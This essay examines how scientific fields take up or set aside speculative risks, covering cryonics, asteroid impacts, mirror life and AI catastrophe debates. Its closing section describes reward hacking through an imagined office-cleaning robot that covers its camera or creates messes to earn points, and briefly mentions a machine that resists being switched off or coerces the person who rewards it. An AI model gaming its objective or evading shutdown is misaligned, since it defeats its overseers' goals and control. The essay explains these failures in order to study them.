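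New bylaws took effect at the Society for Cryobiology, the field's professional body, on 15 September 1982. Under the rule, as it appears in the Society's *Bylaws* (1995), the governors could by a two-thirds vote refuse membership to, suspend or expel anyone who promoted a practice they considered incompatible with the Society's standards, including "freezing deceased persons in the anticipation of their reanimation". Jerry Leaf, a cryonicist and member of the Society, had objected when its president tried to adopt the bylaws at a meeting without a quorum of directors. The Society then balloted all its members, who approved the change by an overwhelming majority. The magazine *Cryonics* (2018) reported that the Society removed the words about reanimation in December 2017 and announced the revision the following month, but kept the general power to expel.

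Peter Mazur, a director of the Society, explained the motive in a 1986 letter to its lawyer. He wrote that association with "body-freezers" would have "a highly detrimental effect on a legitimate field of science" and would therefore damage cryobiologists' careers. He also feared that members would leave. He added that the directors were concerned partly because they thought cryonics had no scientific validity, partly because of the publicity it attracted and partly because of the fees its practitioners charged. No comparable document from Asilomar or the AAAI panel links an exclusion so directly to the field's reputation.

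The Society's treatment of two research abstracts is the clearest example of a field excluding work without rebutting it. In 1985 cryonicists presented research at the Society's annual meeting on cooling dogs and replacing their blood. The research did not depend on whether the dead can be revived. The board voted ten to none, with one abstention, to keep the abstracts out of the Society's journal because publishing them "would be detrimental to the Society". The board did not mention any scientific error in its motion. James Southard, the Society's vice-president, later said on television that reviewers had found the work was not bona fide science, but that was not the reason recorded in the minutes.

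The cryobiologists also had good reasons to keep their distance. Cryonics groups were charging to store bodies for later revival, at extremely low temperatures from which nobody had revived a mammal. In 1979 nine abandoned bodies were found thawed and decomposed in a cryonics group's crypt at Chatsworth, California. Shoffstall (2016), in *Failed Futures, Broken Promises, and the Prospect of Cybernetic Immortality*, calls this the most significant event in the history of cryonics. The membership rule followed three years later. A professional society could reasonably refuse to be associated with such businesses, but it didn't have to reject sound work on dogs to do so.

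Expert opinion is now less one-sided than the 1982 vote. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (McKenzie, 2026) surveyed 334 American physicians in October 2025. Their median estimate was a 25.5 per cent chance that preservation under ideal conditions could keep enough information in the brain for future revival. Revival itself would also need a repair technology that nobody has, and 47 per cent of the physicians called preservation for revival implausible. Brain scientists do not yet know exactly what a preservation method would have to save. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, and 70.5 per cent agreed that connections between neurons are the main way the brain maintains long-term memories, but the respondents did not agree on which physical details matter.

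### Did the outsiders provoke their exclusion?

In 2017 Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, looked for lessons in how young fields grow. He chose cases partly because they resembled research on the risks of advanced AI, which his employer was funding. His report, *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, groups cryonics with molecular manufacturing because both grew very slowly. Cryonics organisations had by then preserved only about 250 people in half a century.

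Muehlhauser suggested that advocates of both ideas had helped to provoke scientists in neighboring fields by seeking a popular audience before doing much technical work and by speaking dismissively of established researchers. Cryobiologists and chemists resented the attention that these unproven ideas received, and some wrongly suspected that it had also brought in a lot of money. They responded with boundary-work, which cut the advocates off from the people and grants they most needed.

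He was "very uncertain" that any of this had much effect. He wrote that the weakness of the claims about revival and assemblers might alone explain the slow growth. He had investigated both cases quickly, and his account of the campaign against cryonics relied on a history by a cryonicist, which he warned might be biased.

The order of events in cryonics supports only part of his hypothesis. Ettinger's popular book came before most of the technical work, but Rowe was still helping cryonicists four years after it appeared. By Darwin's account, cryonicists did not become aggressive until the mid-1980s, after the Society had adopted its rule. If so, their insults cannot have caused the rule, although Darwin had an obvious reason to remember his own side as polite.

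Darwin also describes a more immediate trigger. At the Society's meeting in June 1981, a session chairman invited him to show slides of a cryonics procedure to about 15 people. A cryobiologist sympathetic to cryonics later told him that the Society's officers were alarmed, and that people asked what would have happened if a reporter had been there. His account fits Mazur's letter. The officers apparently feared that the public would confuse cryobiology with cryonics, with some reason, since people looking for information about cryonics often contacted the Society first.

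In nanotechnology, popular outreach had mixed effects. Drexler published *Engines of Creation* six years before his technical book *Nanosystems*, the order Muehlhauser's hypothesis requires. But the popular book also drew Smalley into the field before he and Drexler quarrelled. The rival explanation, that the claims were weak, accounts well for the lack of grants in both fields, but not for the rejected dog experiments or for Congress replacing a study of whether molecular manufacturing could work.

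### How astronomers made the asteroid hazard countable

For most of the twentieth century, astronomers paid little attention to the asteroids and comets that pass near Earth (Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg, *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research*, 2022). The first major search began only in 1973, according to The Space Review's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (2022). Scientists who proposed defending the planet complained that their idea met a "giggle factor" because it sounded like a film plot.

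Physical evidence made the risk of asteroid and comet impacts harder to ridicule. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues reported that rock from about the time the dinosaurs died out was rich in iridium, an element that is rare in Earth's crust but more common in asteroids. Geologists later identified a huge buried crater of the right age in Mexico. In July 1994 astronomers watched fragments of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter. *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, by Landis, Johnson and Fast, dates the agency's programme to the aftermath of that collision.

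Astronomers could also estimate how often such impacts happen, by counting craters and the asteroids they saw through telescopes. Suppose that an impact large enough to kill a quarter of humanity happens once every 500,000 years, roughly what researchers assumed in the early 1990s. An average person's risk of dying in one in any given year is then

1/500,000 × 1/4 = 1 in 2,000,000.

Over a 75-year life, the chance of dying in an asteroid impact comes to about 1 in 27,000. *Asteroid impact study finds effects of collisions or explosions on small asteroids* describes a hearing at which a congressman quoted a similar figure, 1 in 20,000, and said it was the same as the chance of dying in an aeroplane crash. The comparison is a little misleading, because aeroplanes crash every year and a large impact would almost certainly not happen in anyone's lifetime. But it let officials weigh asteroids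 against dangers they already spent money on.

Astronomers could also measure their progress. If they find 900 of 1,000 large asteroids near Earth and none is on a collision course, the remaining risk comes only from the 100 they have missed, so it falls to about a tenth of what it was without anyone moving an asteroid. By 2002 they had found more than 600 of an estimated 1,000 objects wider than a kilometre. NOIRLab, which runs American observatories, quotes a 2002 workshop's description of impacts as the "only major natural hazard" that people could in principle predict and even eliminate.

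The same methods work for a single asteroid. Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin (2026), in *Enabling planetary defense*, recall that 2024 YR4, discovered in December 2024, initially had a 1.3 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. If its possible positions on the day of the potential impact formed a line a million kilometres long, all equally likely, Earth, which is about 12,700 kilometres wide, would cover 1.3 per cent of the line. If new observations shortened the line to 400,000 kilometres and Earth was still on it, the chance would rise to about 3 per cent. If the line no longer crossed Earth, the chance would fall to zero. These lengths are illustrative, but the estimate for 2024 YR4 did rise to about 3 per cent before astronomers ruled out the impact.

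Even with these advantages, the money came slowly. *Preparing for Planetary Defense* (Johnson, 1995) describes two workshops that Congress ordered in 1990, one on finding asteroids and the other on stopping them. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020, but provided no money for the search. The National Academies' *Interim Report on Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies* later found that the government was spending almost nothing on ways to prevent an impact.

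*How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019) reports that NASA had found only 40 per cent of those objects by January 2019, although its planetary defence budget had grown more than fortyfold over ten years. In 2013 a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people, mostly with broken glass. NASA formally took on planetary defence in 2016. On 26 September 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos, which shortened the asteroid's orbit around a larger one by about half an hour.

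Astronomers thus gained money by taking up this risk, and some also gained military partners. The workshop on stopping asteroids met in January 1992 at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, according to the *Proceedings of the Near-Earth-Object Interception workshop*. Time's *Look Out* called the discussions "tumultuous" but reported general agreement on sending a rocket with a warhead to push a threatening object aside. Mellor (2007), in *Colliding Worlds*, argued that astronomers' stories of a deadly threat and a technological rescue had drawn them towards weapons scientists and helped legitimise war in space. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro had warned in 1994 that a system able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it.

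This criticism is a reminder that self-interest can lead a field to take up a risk as well as to disown one. But it does not rebut the evidence of craters, just as Mazur's worries about careers did not rebut the case for cryonics. Nor were the astronomers simply recruiting for the weapons laboratories. Some of the astronomers at Los Alamos disliked the weapons scientists' proposals, and NASA's eventual test used a collision instead of an explosive.

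Taking up the risk could also embarrass the field. In March 1998 an astronomer's calculation implied a chance of more than 1 in 1,000 that a mile-wide asteroid would hit Earth 30 years later. The story dominated the news for a day before other astronomers corrected it. Researchers could recover from such mistakes because anyone with the observations could check the orbit.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things use mainly one form of each. Their proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, for example, and the sugars in their DNA are right-handed. Chemists can already make some of the reversed molecules, which might be useful as drugs because the body's enzymes don't easily break them down. Nobody has made mirror life, which Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) define in *Principles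 for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* as a hypothetical organism, such as a bacterium, that consists of reversed proteins and genetic material.

Until 2024 mirror life was a respectable long-term goal. The US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million in related grants in 2019, according to Particle News' *Scientists renew push to ban mirror life research after new warning*. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, was among those working towards a mirror cell. In December 2024 she and 37 other scientists, including the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, warned in the journal Science that nobody should create one. They published a technical report of about 300 pages with the warning.

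Their argument began with immune systems, which recognise and destroy bacteria using molecules that have to fit together. A reversed molecule may fit no better than a left hand in a right glove. The viruses and predators that limit natural bacteria might fail against mirror bacteria for the same reason. A mirror bacterium would struggle to digest most ordinary food, which could limit its growth, but it might still grow on some simple nutrients that have no left or right form. The group concluded that such an organism might spread widely and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They thought building one was probably at least a decade away.

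Several members of the group had begun as sceptics but changed their minds after specialists in immunity, plant disease and ecology failed to identify a natural barrier that would reliably contain a mirror bacterium. This gave them a reason to abandon the aim of making one, rather than merely hide it from the public. Researchers also had fairly little to lose, because nobody could yet make a mirror cell, whereas Berg and his colleagues had asked scientists in 1974 to postpone experiments they could already do. The group wanted work on mirror molecules to continue, so researchers could keep most of the useful chemistry.

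Critics disagreed about how much caution was needed. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who makes mirror-image enzymes, has argued that a living mirror cell is still a long way off and that fear of it should not hold back research on molecules. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at a British think tank, was disappointed that scientific bodies had not imposed an immediate moratorium.

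Official bodies have mostly accepted the warning, though few have made binding rules. At the anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, participants signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Adamala told NPR that the biologists of 1975 had been combining properties of existing organisms, which was very different from engineering something from scratch that does not exist in nature. More than 150 experts met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, while Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused.

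Like the scientists, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board rated the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high", according to its brief as quoted by United Nations University. In October 2025, a Carnegie Endowment working group recommended an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, followed by stronger government action. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, urged American officials to start work on legislation and treaties at the same time, because both take years. The July 2026 US policy on dangerous pathogen research denies federal money to anyone creating mirror organisms but does not outlaw private work.

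These bodies did not all reach their views independently. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, an organisation concerned with the risk, asked for the National Academies workshop. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) lists unresolved technical questions from the participants, including how to detect mirror life. Agreement among committees is good evidence that a field has taken a risk seriously, but it cannot replace experiments on whether a mirror bacterium would escape an immune system. Researchers can study parts of that question with mirror molecules.

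### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who warned or advocated | Measurable? | Cost to existing work | Effect on funding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA accidents | Insiders | Only later | High | Safety rules became a condition of grants | Taken up |
| Recombinant DNA misuse | Insiders | No | Unclear | None known | Set aside |
| Molecular assemblers | Outsiders | No | Low | Critics feared losing public support | Mostly excluded |
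| Superhuman AI, to 2016 | Mostly outsiders | No | Low | Some feared losses, but investment grew | Mostly dismissed |
| Cryonics (a promise, not a risk) | Outsiders and a few insiders | No | Mainly reputation | Cryobiologists feared for their careers | Expelled |
| Asteroid impacts | Insiders | Yes | None | Large gain, after a delay | Taken up |
| Mirror life | Insiders | Not yet | Low | Some funders ruled out mirror organisms | Taken up |

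Insiders raised all three risks that fields took up. They could publish in the right journals, and colleagues could not easily call them ignorant. But Richard Novick was an insider too, and the organisers of Asilomar still left out his warning about weapons. Measurement helped astronomers justify a budget, yet biologists acted on recombinant DNA and mirror life before anyone could quantify either danger.

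The amount of disruption to existing work is a poor guide to whether a field will take up a risk. Recombinant DNA researchers accepted a moratorium and expensive laboratories, while chemists would have lost almost nothing from a $5 million study of molecular manufacturing. Competition over a field's name may matter more. Drexler and the mainstream chemists both claimed the word "nanotechnology", and the public confused cryonics with cryobiology. In both cases, established scientists could lose standing because of what an outsider said. Asteroid hunters and the critics of mirror life did not put their colleagues in that position. This explanation does not cover the misuse of recombinant DNA, and it was drawn from these cases, so they cannot be used to test it.

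Seven cases are too few to settle the matter anyway. Even if each of the four factors in the table had only two possible values, there would be 16 combinations, and most have no example here. The asteroid case also differs from the others in an important way, because astronomers do not cause asteroid impacts and nobody could respond to their warning by regulating astronomy. The cases are not independent either, since the scientists who worried about mirror life knew the history of Asilomar and met there.

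The choice of cases is a bigger problem. They are famous because people fought over them or because the field eventually acted, so the table leaves out warnings that were ignored and forgotten. Some of the labels are also debatable. Drexler is classed as an outsider although he had a doctorate from MIT, and it is easier to class him that way knowing that he lost. A fairer test would collect warnings from old conference programmes and rejected grant applications, classify them without knowing what happened next, and then check which ones their fields took up.

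## Arguments for and against setting speculative risks aside

A field may be right to set a speculative risk aside even if it does so to protect itself. Time and money are limited, and researchers who study a danger that never arrives could have worked on an existing one. Philosophers debated this at length in the years after the nanotechnology dispute, and critics of AI companies now make a similar argument about talk of human extinction.

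### From "if" to "then"

In *If and Then* (2007), the German philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann criticised ethicists for debating immortality, thought-reading machines and other technologies that might remove human limits. He noticed that their arguments began with a possibility and ended by demanding a response to it. For example, if molecular manufacturing might arrive within 20 to 50 years, then society had to prepare for an age of abundance. By the end, the ethicists were treating the possibility as a fact, and readers came away thinking they had to respond to something nobody had shown was coming.

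One of Nordmann's examples came from the draft minutes of a workshop on brain implants. In 2002 paralysed patients could send a computer 2 bits of information per minute, and four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. The minutes suggested that at a similar rate of progress such devices might match natural speech by 2020. But if the speed rose by the same amount each year, it would reach only 173 bits per minute by 2020, and if it multiplied by 20 every four years, it would reach 1.4 million. Two measurements are too few to tell which pattern will hold. Nordmann doubted there was any trend to extend, because moving a cursor by concentrating is a different task from transmitting a thought.

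Nordmann also objected to enthusiasts shifting the burden of proof. Nick Bostrom had written that assuming artificial intelligence to be impossible or thousands of years away was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, so people should consider that intelligent machines might exist within 50 years. Nordmann compared this to creationists who demand equal treatment for their doctrine because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution. He was right that ignorance does not make a possibility likely, but even a modest chance of intelligent machines would have been reason enough to consider them. Nordmann's example also looks weaker now. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Britain's prime minister convened an international summit on existential risks from AI in 2023, 16 years after Nordmann's objection.

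Nordmann's main practical point was that ethical concern is a scarce resource. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) counted more than 100 papers and reports on the ethics and social effects of nanotechnology, and thought most of this work was too futuristic. Ethicists were discussing thought-reading machines while mostly overlooking deep-brain stimulation, which already helped patients with Parkinson's disease but could alter their moods and even personalities.

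Nordmann and Rip aimed this criticism at hype as well as fear. They observed that nanotechnology's most visionary promoters were the first to call for ethical debate, because debating a promise seriously makes it more believable. A field that followed Nordmann and Rip's advice consistently would have to set aside its own talk of industrial revolutions as well as its critics' talk of disaster, but the nanotechnology programme's supporters continued to make such promises.

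Nordmann accepted speculation as a way for people to reflect on what they value, much as philosophers imagine a brain in a vat without believing in one. He also thought people could recognise a reasonable extrapolation by checking whether research that somebody was already funding relied on it. This test would have worked well for mirror life, because the US government had paid for research in that direction, but it works badly when the people excluding an idea also control the money. American agencies declined to fund molecular manufacturing, and by this test their refusal would itself count as a reason not to discuss the technology.

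### False alarms and vague hazards

Nordmann and Rip warned that worries about the most futuristic visions could create doubts about all nanotechnology research. They did not try to measure this effect, but it is plausible that people stop trusting a field, or stop listening to warnings, after several predicted dangers fail to occur.

Some false alarms are unavoidable. Suppose that scientists receive 100 unrelated warnings, each with a 1 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all 100 are wrong is

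0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

Scientists could investigate every warning, make no mistakes and still have a better than one in three chance of finding nothing. Emergency departments accept this kind of result. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas's observation that they tolerate a very high rate of false positives to avoid missing a heart attack. Patients rarely resent learning that their hearts are healthy, presumably because the doctor said only that it was worth checking. Scientists who raise a false alarm thus lose less trust if they said only that the risk should be investigated than if they predicted a catastrophe.

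Vagueness is a more serious problem for rule-makers. Nordmann (2010), in *Philosophy of technoscience in the regime of vigilance*, argued that nanotechnology, understood as an endless set of things people might build from atoms, was too amorphous to regulate deliberately, and that regulators who tried to anticipate it would move from checking products to checking research and then researchers' ambitions. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes a similar complaint about superhuman machines, arguing that money and attention are going to forms of governance that nobody can design until such a machine exists.

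Vagueness is a good argument against writing detailed rules for a machine that nobody can describe. The National Institutes of Health was guessing at the hazards in 1976, but it could write detailed rules because it knew which organisms researchers were using and how to contain them. Vagueness is a poor argument against a study, however, since one purpose of a study is to make a hazard less vague. Nordmann and Rip themselves complained that few institutions had any incentive to give claims about nanotechnology a "reality check". The study of molecular manufacturing that the House of Representatives voted for in 2003 would have provided that check.

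### Importance, exploration and the burden of proof

In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, the philosopher Rebecca Roache called the issue of speculation a red herring, because what matters is directing effort towards whatever is most valuable. She argued that a rule against speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important projects in ethics. She also pointed out that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can recommend preparing for a very unlikely outcome if it would be bad enough.

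Roache accepts that attention is scarce but would ration it by weighing how likely an outcome is against how much is at stake, whereas Nordmann gave priority to what is happening now. Deep-brain stimulation might still deserve more attention than thought-reading machines, but people would have to compare the two to find out.

Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, conceded more to the critics. In a 2010 paper, he agreed that speculation has a place in thinking about future technology, provided that people first clarify what kind of knowledge it rests on. He classed the result as "explorative philosophy" rather than applied ethics, since it examines what visions of the future mean and what they assume. On this view, someone can explore a possibility without predicting it or telling a government what to do about it. Readers easily miss this distinction. Drexler described a worst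 case as a caution, and it became the best-known part of his work.

*Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) offers some experimental support for exploring speculative risks. Participants identified possible harms from medical AI, which the researchers sorted into 17 types. In the control group, three types accounted for 79 per cent of the answers. Speculative stories made the answers more varied, and adding interactive discussion increased the variety further. The researchers measured this variety as entropy, which was 2.33 in the control group, 2.93 with stories and 3.70 with stories and discussion, equivalent to about 5, 8 and 13 equally common types of harm. The experiment shows that stories can widen the range of harms people consider, but not that the additional harms are likely.

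Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded a Cambridge centre for studying existential risk, argues that the burden of proof should fall on people who want to set a possible catastrophe aside. His slogan, "big bang, low bar", means that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He cites the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who thought it was too cold to launch. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but the agency's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

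Price discusses an objection known as Pascal's mugging. If even tiny probabilities count, anyone can demand anything by describing a large enough disaster. He answers that people have to rely on the expertise of those raising the concern, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. This answer works reasonably well for AI, where eminent researchers are among those worried. It would have helped less with molecular assemblers, because chemists and Drexler's supporters disagreed about whose expertise counted.

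A low bar for examining a risk also doesn't justify unlimited spending on it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points to legislation and to the more than $600 million that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, has received. It argues that concern on this scale needs a correspondingly strong argument, and it challenges recent versions of one of the two main arguments for concern, that capable machines would tend to seek power. Price's principle is compatible with that demand, because a weak argument can justify a $5 million study without justifying a $600 million campaign.

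### Why a field refuses a study that society should want

Suppose that a $5 million study concerns a hazard with a 1 per cent chance of being real. If the hazard is real, it will cause $10 billion of damage, and the study would lead people to take steps that halve the damage. The study's expected benefit is

0.01 × 0.5 × $10 billion = $50 million,

ten times its cost. Now suppose that researchers in the field concerned have a combined budget of $1 billion. They fear that the study will alarm the public and create a 10 per cent chance of a 10 per cent budget cut. Their expected loss is

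0.1 × 0.1 × $1 billion = $10 million.

The $50 million benefit goes mostly to people outside the field, an effect economists call an externality. If researchers receive 1 per cent of it, they gain $500,000 and lose $10 million, so they have a reason to oppose the study even if someone else pays for it. They would gain overall only if they received more than a fifth of the benefit. Honest, intelligent researchers can therefore make a choice that is bad for everyone else.

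The calculation for society should also include the researchers' loss. If each dollar cut from the field eliminates one dollar's worth of useful research, the study is still worth $50 million − $5 million − $10 million = $35 million to society. But if each dollar cut eliminates research worth more than $4.50, the study does more harm than good. This is the best economic case for keeping quiet about a speculative risk, and it depends on the public overreacting to a study.

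The answer depends heavily on the inputs. The last column of the table below shows what share of the benefit the field would have to receive to break even on the study, assuming someone else pays the $5 million.

| What changes | Expected benefit | Net value to society | Share the field needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50 million | $35 million | 20% |
| Hazard has a 10% chance of being real | $500 million | $485 million | 2% |
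| Hazard has a 0.1% chance of being real | $5 million | −$10 million | Loses even with all of it |
| Only a 1 in 10 chance that anyone acts on the study | $5 million | −$10 million | Loses even with all of it |
| Budget cut has a 1% chance | $50 million | $44 million | 2% |

It is easy to forget that the value of studying a speculative risk depends on the chance that anyone will act on the results. A study that officials ignore is worth very little, even if the hazard is real. For example, the government never set up a programme for the experiments that the National Research Council recommended in 2006.

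The calculation also fits some of the earlier cases. Recombinant DNA researchers would have been among the first victims of a laboratory accident, so they stood to gain a larger share of the benefit from preventing one. Astronomers expected their budgets to grow if people took asteroids seriously, so they had a reason to raise the alarm even if they gained nothing else. But in both cases, the researchers may simply have been worried about the danger.

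Nordmann could fairly object that the 1 per cent is invented. At 0.1 per cent, the same study would be a waste of money, and experts may be unable to tell which figure is right. This is a reason to start with something cheaper than a full study, such as asking specialists what evidence would change their minds, and not to leave the decision to the field. Its members may in good faith choose the number that protects their budgets, though people who raise the alarm for a living have the opposite incentive.

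### Does talk of AI catastrophe distract from present harms?

In AI, critics argue that scarce attention should go to harms that are already happening. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, and called these the real threat. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, a response to a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, attributed the harms to the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. It called for regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions.

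The critics also say companies benefit from the fear. In June 2023 Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment, weakens the case for regulation and drives countries to compete. It added that such talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Bender was still making the case in 2026, when she told the BBC that companies' warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that drew attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

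Smalley and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation feared that frightening stories would drive money away, but these critics think such stories attract it. Nordmann and Rip's observation about promoters helps explain the difference, because warning that a product could overpower humanity also advertises the product.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* divides the claim into steps and finds most of them poorly supported. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that growth more simply than talk of extinction does. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on present harms such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. One of the paper's seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer, but readers can check the examples.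 The examples show that politicians can act on present harms while people around them discuss catastrophe, but not how much more politicians would have done otherwise.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on members of the public. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. They randomly assigned participants to read five news items about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to a control group that read nothing. They had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening passages in the style of the New York Times, so that only the content would differ between the groups that read news.

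Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter. Reading about existential risks raised ratings of AI's capability to cause them by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not lower ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, which also rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. In every group of the third experiment, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

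In the second experiment, however, people who read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, chance alone would produce three or four results below the usual 5 per cent threshold. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the threshold, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051. The third experiment found a small, statistically insignificant rise. Its reported figures imply that a drop of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely, but it included no Britons, so it did not fully repeat the second experiment.

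This is good evidence that a few alarming articles do not make people care less about present harms. However, the participants read only five items and answered straight away, so the experiments did not test the effect of years of such coverage. Participants could also rate two dangers as more serious without choosing between them, whereas legislators and foundations have to divide limited time and money. The critics' argument is largely about legislators, funders and companies, none of which Hoes and Gilardi studied.

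Newer work has not filled that gap. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found more concern about AI when the message was about nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public action. If so, such warnings may be too weak to distract many voters, but they could still influence a minister. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but lists funding, expertise, regulators' attention and institutional agenda-setting as open questions.

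Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* notes that policymakers moved away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit, after emphasising AI safety at meetings in the previous two years. It supports this shift because resources are limited, but says policymakers should still understand the threat. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that companies tend to work on harms that existing laws cover, such as discrimination and hate speech, and overlook others, including addiction and the loss of human skills. This explanation is untested, but it suggests that present harms can be neglected for reasons unrelated to talk of extinction.

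Researchers could test directly whether talk of catastrophe takes money and time away from present harms. They could count grants for work on those harms, or the hours legislative committees spent on them, before and after a government took up catastrophic risk. They would also need to compare that government with similar ones that did not. Simple totals would be misleading because ChatGPT increased interest in both kinds of risk at once, so spending on present harms could have risen even if talk of catastrophe slowed the increase.

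## How AI safety entered machine learning and where it stands

In 2016, many leading AI researchers still thought superhuman machines were too remote to be worth studying. Ten years later, about one in twelve papers at two of the largest machine-learning conferences dealt with AI safety. Private donors paid for much of the early safety work, and six researchers helped make the subject respectable by describing it in terms their colleagues already used.

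### Private money before public money

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which that year awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects. Open Philanthropy soon became a much larger donor. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a study of conference papers from 2019 to 2026, found Open Philanthropy credited in the acknowledgments of 120 safety papers, and the next largest philanthropic funder in only 10. Companies also paid researchers directly. Google DeepMind employees worked on 107 of the papers, OpenAI employees on 74 and Anthropic employees on 51.

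Public funders came later. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation opened a $20 million programme on the safety of learning systems, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. In July 2025 the British government announced a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Anthropic and Amazon were among its backers.

Drexler's supporters had also relied on private donors, but most of these supporters worked outside universities. Much of the private money for AI safety went to people in computer science departments, who could train students and publish at the main conferences.

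### Turning a remote worry into an engineering problem

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (June 2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues set out five research problems that they thought were ready for experiments. The six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, so they were already part of the field. They wrote that people could discuss accidents productively without invoking "extreme scenarios" such as a superintelligence with the wrong goal, which could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision".

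"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrated each problem with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. The robot might knock over a vase because going around takes longer. It might cheat on the measure of its success. Its owner might be too busy to check its work often enough to train it properly. It might put a wet mop in an electrical socket while experimenting, or bring habits from the office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

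Cheating on the measure is called reward hacking. Suppose that an office contains ten messes and the robot can clean one per minute. At the start of each minute, it loses a point for every mess its camera sees. If it cleans steadily, its total score is

−(10 + 9 + 8 + … + 1) = −55.

If it spends the first minute covering its camera, it loses 10 points and no more after that. The second plan scores far better, although it leaves all ten messes in place.

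The owner could instead award a point for every mess the robot cleans. A robot that cleaned only the existing messes would earn 10 points and stop. But if making a new mess and cleaning it up takes two minutes, a robot with an hour to work could earn another 25 points. Both robots do what the score rewards, without malfunction or malice. Amodei and colleagues suggested several remedies, including combining different measures, preventing the machine from learning how its reward is calculated, and planting a loophole to reveal cheating. They expected none of these to solve the problem completely.

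Wiener had described the same fault in 1960 using the example of a bottle factory, but researchers could now test it in a simulation within a few days. Someone who thought superintelligence was centuries away could still work on reward hacking, because it also causes failures in advertising software and programs that play video games. A student could publish the results without taking a position on human extinction. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* credits the paper with turning the concerns of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into a technical agenda.

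The cleaning robot's owner can always switch it off, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared a machine that would prevent this. Amodei and colleagues mentioned that danger only in passing. They noted that a machine whose reward came from a person might have an incentive to coerce or harm that person, and that a sufficiently capable one might see through a trip wire. They did not estimate how likely such a machine was or when it might arrive. Like the organisers of Asilomar, they left out deliberate misuse, because they defined accidents as unintended behaviour. They supported separate work on security, fairness and policy.

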